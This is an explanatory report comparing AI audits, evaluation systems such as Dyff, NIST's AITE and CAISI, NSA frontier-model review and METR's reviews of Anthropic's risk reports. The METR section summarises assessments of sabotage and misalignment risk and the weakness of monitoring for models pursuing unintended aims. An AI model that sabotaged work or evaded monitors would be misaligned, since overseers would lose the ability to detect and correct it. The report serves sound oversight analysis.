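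The authority has to keep its test data secret because of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. If a public test contained 200 Somali names, a developer could train a model to find all 200, and the model might still miss most others. Its score would then overstate how well it handles Somali names. Clever Hans, the horse in the post's title, similarly appeared to do arithmetic by stamping a hoof but was responding to his owner's body language.

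Chadda and colleagues therefore designed a system in which the test data never leaves the authority:

1. The owner of a model uploads it to the authority, or selects one from a public library.
2. The authority runs the secret data through the model on its own computers.
3. It combines the raw results into a dated report that gives overall findings without the individual test items.
4. When the model changes, the authority runs the test again, so that a buyer can compare the old and new versions.

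When the test names are kept secret, a developer who learns that a model does badly on Arabic names has to look for the general cause, as Chadda and colleagues intend, but an analyst might need to know exactly which names the model misses. Secrecy also gives only partial protection in this case, because IQT Labs had already described the name-swapping method and put code for it online. A developer could build a similar test to practice on, even without the authority's list of names.

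Chadda and colleagues demonstrated the system by running a version of the RoBERTa audit's name test on three freely available models, all adapted for named entity recognition, to see which suited particular languages. One is a French model and another was trained on English, so large differences between languages would not be surprising. The comparison is therefore better evidence that the system runs than that it can distinguish between models that perform similarly. They also showed that the software could handle a different task by testing six versions of an image-recognition model on blurred and otherwise damaged pictures, looking for the smallest version that still performed acceptably.

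The report on the three language models makes no recommendation, because the right choice depends on how a buyer will use the model. That is reasonable, but it does not fit well with Chadda and colleagues' aim for the authority to act as a "release gate" that a model must pass before deployment. Such a gate requires a passing score. Without one, the authority can tell an agency which of the three models finds the most Somali names, but not whether that model is good enough. The agency would still have to set that threshold itself, as it does under ODNI's framework.

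Chadda and colleagues do address the framework's other gap, its lack of specific tests. They cite the framework among documents that describe what to test but not how, which they think encourages "superficial box-checking". They illustrate a better approach mainly with Facebook's failure to flag posts in Arabic, Somali and Kiswahili that contained propaganda for the armed group al-Shabaab. After such a failure, a team could collect posts that the system should have caught, add them to the authority's secret data and test every later version against them. A buyer who needs those languages could also run the test before choosing a product. Chadda and colleagues only speculate that Facebook's problem lay in recognizing names, but the procedure would work whatever the cause, provided that the new test reproduced the failure.

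A standing test repeats only part of an audit. The name test is easy to automate, but the authority would not have found the flaw in Jupyter, which Ashley noticed by accident. It also would not discover that users misunderstand what a tool does. An agency that relied only on the authority would test for known problems more consistently but would probably find fewer new ones.

Chadda and colleagues released their software, Dyff, as open source. Anyone can use it to set up an evaluation authority, including an intelligence agency that wants to test models on its own computers with classified data. This makes Dyff the most practical result of the audits for an agency to adopt. The paper does not name any agency that had adopted it, though an agency running a private copy would have little reason to announce it.

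## How agencies and outside auditors assess AI, compared with the audits

The Defense Department had an official position on testing AI before IQT Labs' first audit. In February 2020 it adopted five ethical principles, which call for AI that is responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Under the "equitable" principle, the department commits to minimizing unintended bias. Under "reliable," a system must have well-defined uses, and the department must test its safety, security and effectiveness for those uses. In May 2021, two months before Brennen and Ashley started on FakeFinder, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks ordered the department to put the principles into practice. A defense office that now tests for bias, or asks what a model is for before judging it, could therefore have learned to do so from its own leadership rather than from IQT Labs.

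### Defense

In June 2022 Hicks signed an implementation pathway that assigned specific offices to write guidance, train staff and build tools. The department's Chief Digital and AI Office released the resulting toolkit in November 2023. It is a voluntary set of questions, worksheets and software for a project team to work through from first design to daily use.

IQT Labs had finished its three audits by then, so the toolkit could have drawn on them, but the office named other foundations: NIST's AI RMF and Playbook, an engineering standard, and guidelines published in November 2021 by the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military. The Playbook lists the RoBERTa audit once, which is a weak, indirect link between IQT Labs and the toolkit. The Defense Innovation Unit's staff had been trying out the ethical principles on their own prototype projects since 2020.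 Like IQT Labs, they had to turn broad principles into tasks a project team could carry out, and the two groups probably arrived at similar answers in parallel.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth changed the emphasis in his AI strategy of January 2026. He wanted the department to be able to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release, and listed testing and certification among the sources of delay to remove. Under the strategy, "responsible AI" came to mean models free of ideological tuning, under contracts that allow any lawful use. Hegseth did not formally withdraw the principles of 2020, but a manager who reads both documents will have little doubt that he cares more about the new strategy.

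Each of IQT Labs' audits took months, so an audit of that kind could not meet a 30-day deadline. The military would be using a new model long before it received the findings. A standing test of the kind Chadda and colleagues proposed could meet the deadline if someone had already built it.

Many offices share the testing. Program offices and their contractors test systems during development, the military services run operational tests, and a small central office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees the tests of major systems and reports to Congress. Hegseth cut that office's staff by about half in May 2025. Congress has since added oversight. Its defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 requires a cross-functional team to oversee the assessment of AI models and to write a department-wide framework for it by June 2027. The framework will be the department's first real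 chance to specify which tests a model needs and how well it must do on them, which ODNI left open in 2020.

The department's best-known decision about an AI supplier arose from a disagreement over permitted uses and had little to do with testing. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) describes a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over safety guardrails that Anthropic wanted in its government contracts. In March, Hegseth moved to remove the company from military workflows, but the NSA, which is part of the department, kept working with it. An audit of how well the model performed would not have settled the dispute.

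### The intelligence agencies

ODNI's ethics framework remains in place but still includes no tests. The governance framework that the Biden White House issued for national security AI in October 2024 goes further, instructing agencies to assess the risks of high-impact uses, test the systems in realistic conditions before deployment, look for harmful bias and keep monitoring afterwards. These steps closely resemble what IQT Labs did. However, the same White House had given civilian agencies very similar instructions seven months earlier, which is a simpler explanation for the wording than the three audits.

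John Ratcliffe, who approved the ethics framework in 2020 as director of national intelligence, is now the CIA's director. In the summer of 2026 he stressed speed, saying, "We simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach to emerging tech," as DiMolfetta reported in *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI* (2026). ODNI never asked for zero risk, and its framework lets managers decide how much bias they will accept, so his position is less of a reversal than it sounds. But a risk is only "smart" if somebody has measured it, and the CIA can correct course only if somebody notices the errors once the system is in use. IQT Labs offered a way to measure risks, but it had less to offer on correcting course because it left out the framework's sections on periodic review and stewardship.

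Ratcliffe also reorganized the CIA's technology offices. According to SC Media's *CIA reorganizes to embrace AI and quantum computing* (2026), the changes should make it easier to buy commercial technology, and the digital innovation office is now the Directorate of Mission Systems, which focuses on cybersecurity and data infrastructure. The digital innovation office had worked with IQT Labs on war games. SC Media's brief summary does not mention AI testing.

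The NSA has taken on far more AI assessment. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that gives it a central role in assessing the most capable commercial models. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how good a model is at advanced cyber operations, and to set the level at which it becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. Developers may then give the government access up to 30 days before a wider release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). Participation is voluntary, and Insurance Journal noted that the order gave no specifics on safety testing.

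Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said in August that the agency wanted "access to all the models". Bennet (2026), in *Tim Kosiba*, reports that this could mean using a company-hosted service, running the model inside a government-controlled environment, or using it to test the security of classified networks. Kosiba did not name the companies involved or confirm that any of them had let the NSA see an unreleased model. Part of the aim was to buy and field the technology faster. Kosiba also promised that a person would "double-, triple-check" that the NSA uses models' output legally, but this safeguard does not measure how often a model is wrong.

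By December the testing seemed to have much greater consequences. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". VandeHei likens this to a secret regulatory regime. The report doesn't identify the models, the grounds for rejecting them, or how firmly the government could have insisted under a voluntary scheme. In a related case, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause that work, and it is unclear whether all of them did.

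If VandeHei is right, government assessments have changed what companies release, a much larger effect than any known to have come from IQT Labs' work. The NSA's benchmark is meant to find models that are dangerously good at something, whereas IQT Labs looked for ways a tool could fail its users. A model could pass the NSA's process because it is bad at hacking and still miss half the Arabic names in a set of documents. The order provides a threshold, which the IQT Labs audits mostly lacked, but that threshold is for closer scrutiny and would not help an analyst decide whether to trust a model's output.

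### NIST's standards and its new tests

Civilian agencies split the work between general guidance, tests for dangerous abilities and tests of performance. The guidance is under political pressure. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to revise the AI RMF by removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Some of IQT Labs' bias work compared results by ethnicity. Dropping such work because of the revision would be a mistake, since uneven errors matter to an intelligence agency whatever its view of diversity policy.

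NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for dangerous abilities. It has voluntary agreements with major developers to evaluate models before release, concentrating on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to the law firm DWT (2026). The practice began under the Biden administration, when Britain was setting up a similar institute. CAISI's focus areas also include spreading US AI abroad and tracking competition with China, according to NIST slides (2026). It has evaluated several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and run a joint exercise with its British counterpart, according to a list of NIST news items. CAISI puts rival models through the same tests, as Chadda and colleagues wanted an evaluation authority to do. However, it chooses which models to test for reasons of national strategy, not to help an analyst who needs a tool for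 reading Somali.

NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a newer program, comes much nearer to the idea. Under the road map published on July 24, 2026, NIST acts as a "neutral 3rd party" and tests models on data that it does not release (NIST 2026). Outside data providers contribute an original dataset and a task and learn how leading models handle it, while outside model providers submit a model and learn how it compares with others on the same data. Keeping the data secret protects the test and lets NIST use data whose owners do not want it distributed.

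AITE closely resembles the evaluation authority. Both have a trusted host, hidden data, a common set of measures and the ability to run an old test on a new model. Neither the road map nor the program's NIST *FAQs* mentions IQT Labs, and NIST could have developed the design without Chadda and colleagues' paper, because it had already been testing face recognition software on withheld images for many years. In 2019, two years before BNH.AI calculated its factor of six for FakeFinder, NIST used such tests to report that false positive rates for many algorithms differed between demographic groups by factors of ten or more. NIST's tests also used far more pictures than BNH.AI's. NIST's own history is therefore the most likely source of AITE, and possibly one source of the audits' ideas too.

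The differences would matter to an intelligence agency. Chadda and colleagues wanted to begin with a known failure, such as the propaganda Facebook missed, and turn it into a permanent test. AITE begins with whatever data people offer, and its first three tasks concern quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics and events in videos. NIST opened the program with results from a single model and plans to expand it in four phases, eventually to hundreds of tasks. NIST intends to handle sensitive but unclassified data, so an agency would have to test on secret material elsewhere, though it could perhaps submit a proxy problem, as IQT Labs liked to do.

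NIST will publish a leaderboard that gives each model's scores with measures of uncertainty, which FakeFinder's bias results should have included. NIST also warns that a model's performance on the few current tasks may not carry over to new ones. NIST sets no passing score and endorses no product, so AITE is not the "release gate" that Chadda and colleagues had in mind.

### Outside auditors

When IQT Labs audited RoBERTa in 2022, few organizations were publishing outside assessments of AI models, and most of those assessments covered finished products. The practice has since grown quickly around the companies that build the most capable models. The best-known outside assessor is METR, a nonprofit that evaluates such models. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, published in October 2025, examined Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed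 very little risk of sabotage. The review drew on both redacted and unredacted drafts. Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they use internally, which METR published as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

By the autumn, companies had pledged, in an accord with the White House, to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the METR team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto what they published.

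METR's review of October 20, 2026 came out a few days after this announcement but under the older terms. Anthropic had argued that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, used only the internal version of Anthropic's report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right. They attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to safeguards or training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk, and they found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think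 its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed.

That last finding is a good argument for letting auditors see more than the public does, but auditors with more access may be unable to publish the evidence they rely on. In October Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it redacted nothing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR saw extensive private data for this assessment, and Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep rival developers from benefiting. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence. METR's accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered another part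 of the risk report, agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Readers have to take such conclusions largely on trust. Outsiders can recheck IQT Labs' published ratios because it worked on public or home-made systems and had nothing to redact, but they can't check METR's November findings in the same way.

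| | IQT Labs audits, 2021–2023 | METR review, October 2026 | METR assessment, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | IQT Labs built two of the three systems | Outside nonprofit, but Anthropic could veto the review | Outside nonprofit, but Anthropic could redact private information |
| Access | The systems' code and models; no real agency users | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Extensive private company data |
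| Target | One tool, for an actual or imagined use | A company's argument that risk from misalignment is low | How far AI speeds up a company's research |
| Consequence | Public advice and one repaired security flaw | Public criticism, no power over release | Public conclusions, with much of the evidence hidden |

*Audit Cards*, by Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), helps show why independence and access deserve their own rows. It scored 20 reports on advanced models, published between 2023 and 2025 by developers and outside groups, for how fully each explained the circumstances of the evaluation. The reports did fairly well at explaining what the evaluators had tested and how, but 13 gave no information about the evaluators' access or resources, and 17 gave none about how the evaluators were chosen or paid. The scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the testing. METR now puts a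 statement about redactions near the top of its reviews, which fills some of this gap. IQT Labs had also been open about its team, schedule and connection to FakeFinder.

METR's independence is contested. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers no. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that hosts some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties would normally have to step aside. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges replies that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. This seems right about authority, and it is the strongest reason for wanting public auditors. It is less persuasive about usefulness, because a reviewer with no power over a company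 can still tell the public that its report is inadequate, as METR did.

A government auditor can have legal authority and knowledge that private groups aren't allowed to hold. VandeHei argues that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to red-team the leading models. But the NSA is also a customer that wants those models quickly, and it works in secret. Outsiders couldn't tell if it rejected a model for a bad reason or approved one because it badly wanted it. METR at least publishes its work, and a private auditor that works with several companies can compare them, as METR began to do in its pilot.

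Internal auditors have the easiest access and can get a fault fixed before anyone relies on the system. The FakeFinder audit shows that they can be frank about their colleagues' work, although a research group with a prototype has much less to lose than a program office with a budget to defend. An outsider without a clearance could not examine most of the systems that intelligence agencies run, so the choice of auditor is often between the team that built the system and another part of the same government. An agency's inspector general is one candidate. It is legally independent and has a right to see records, but it may not have anyone on staff who could have found the flaw in Jupyter.
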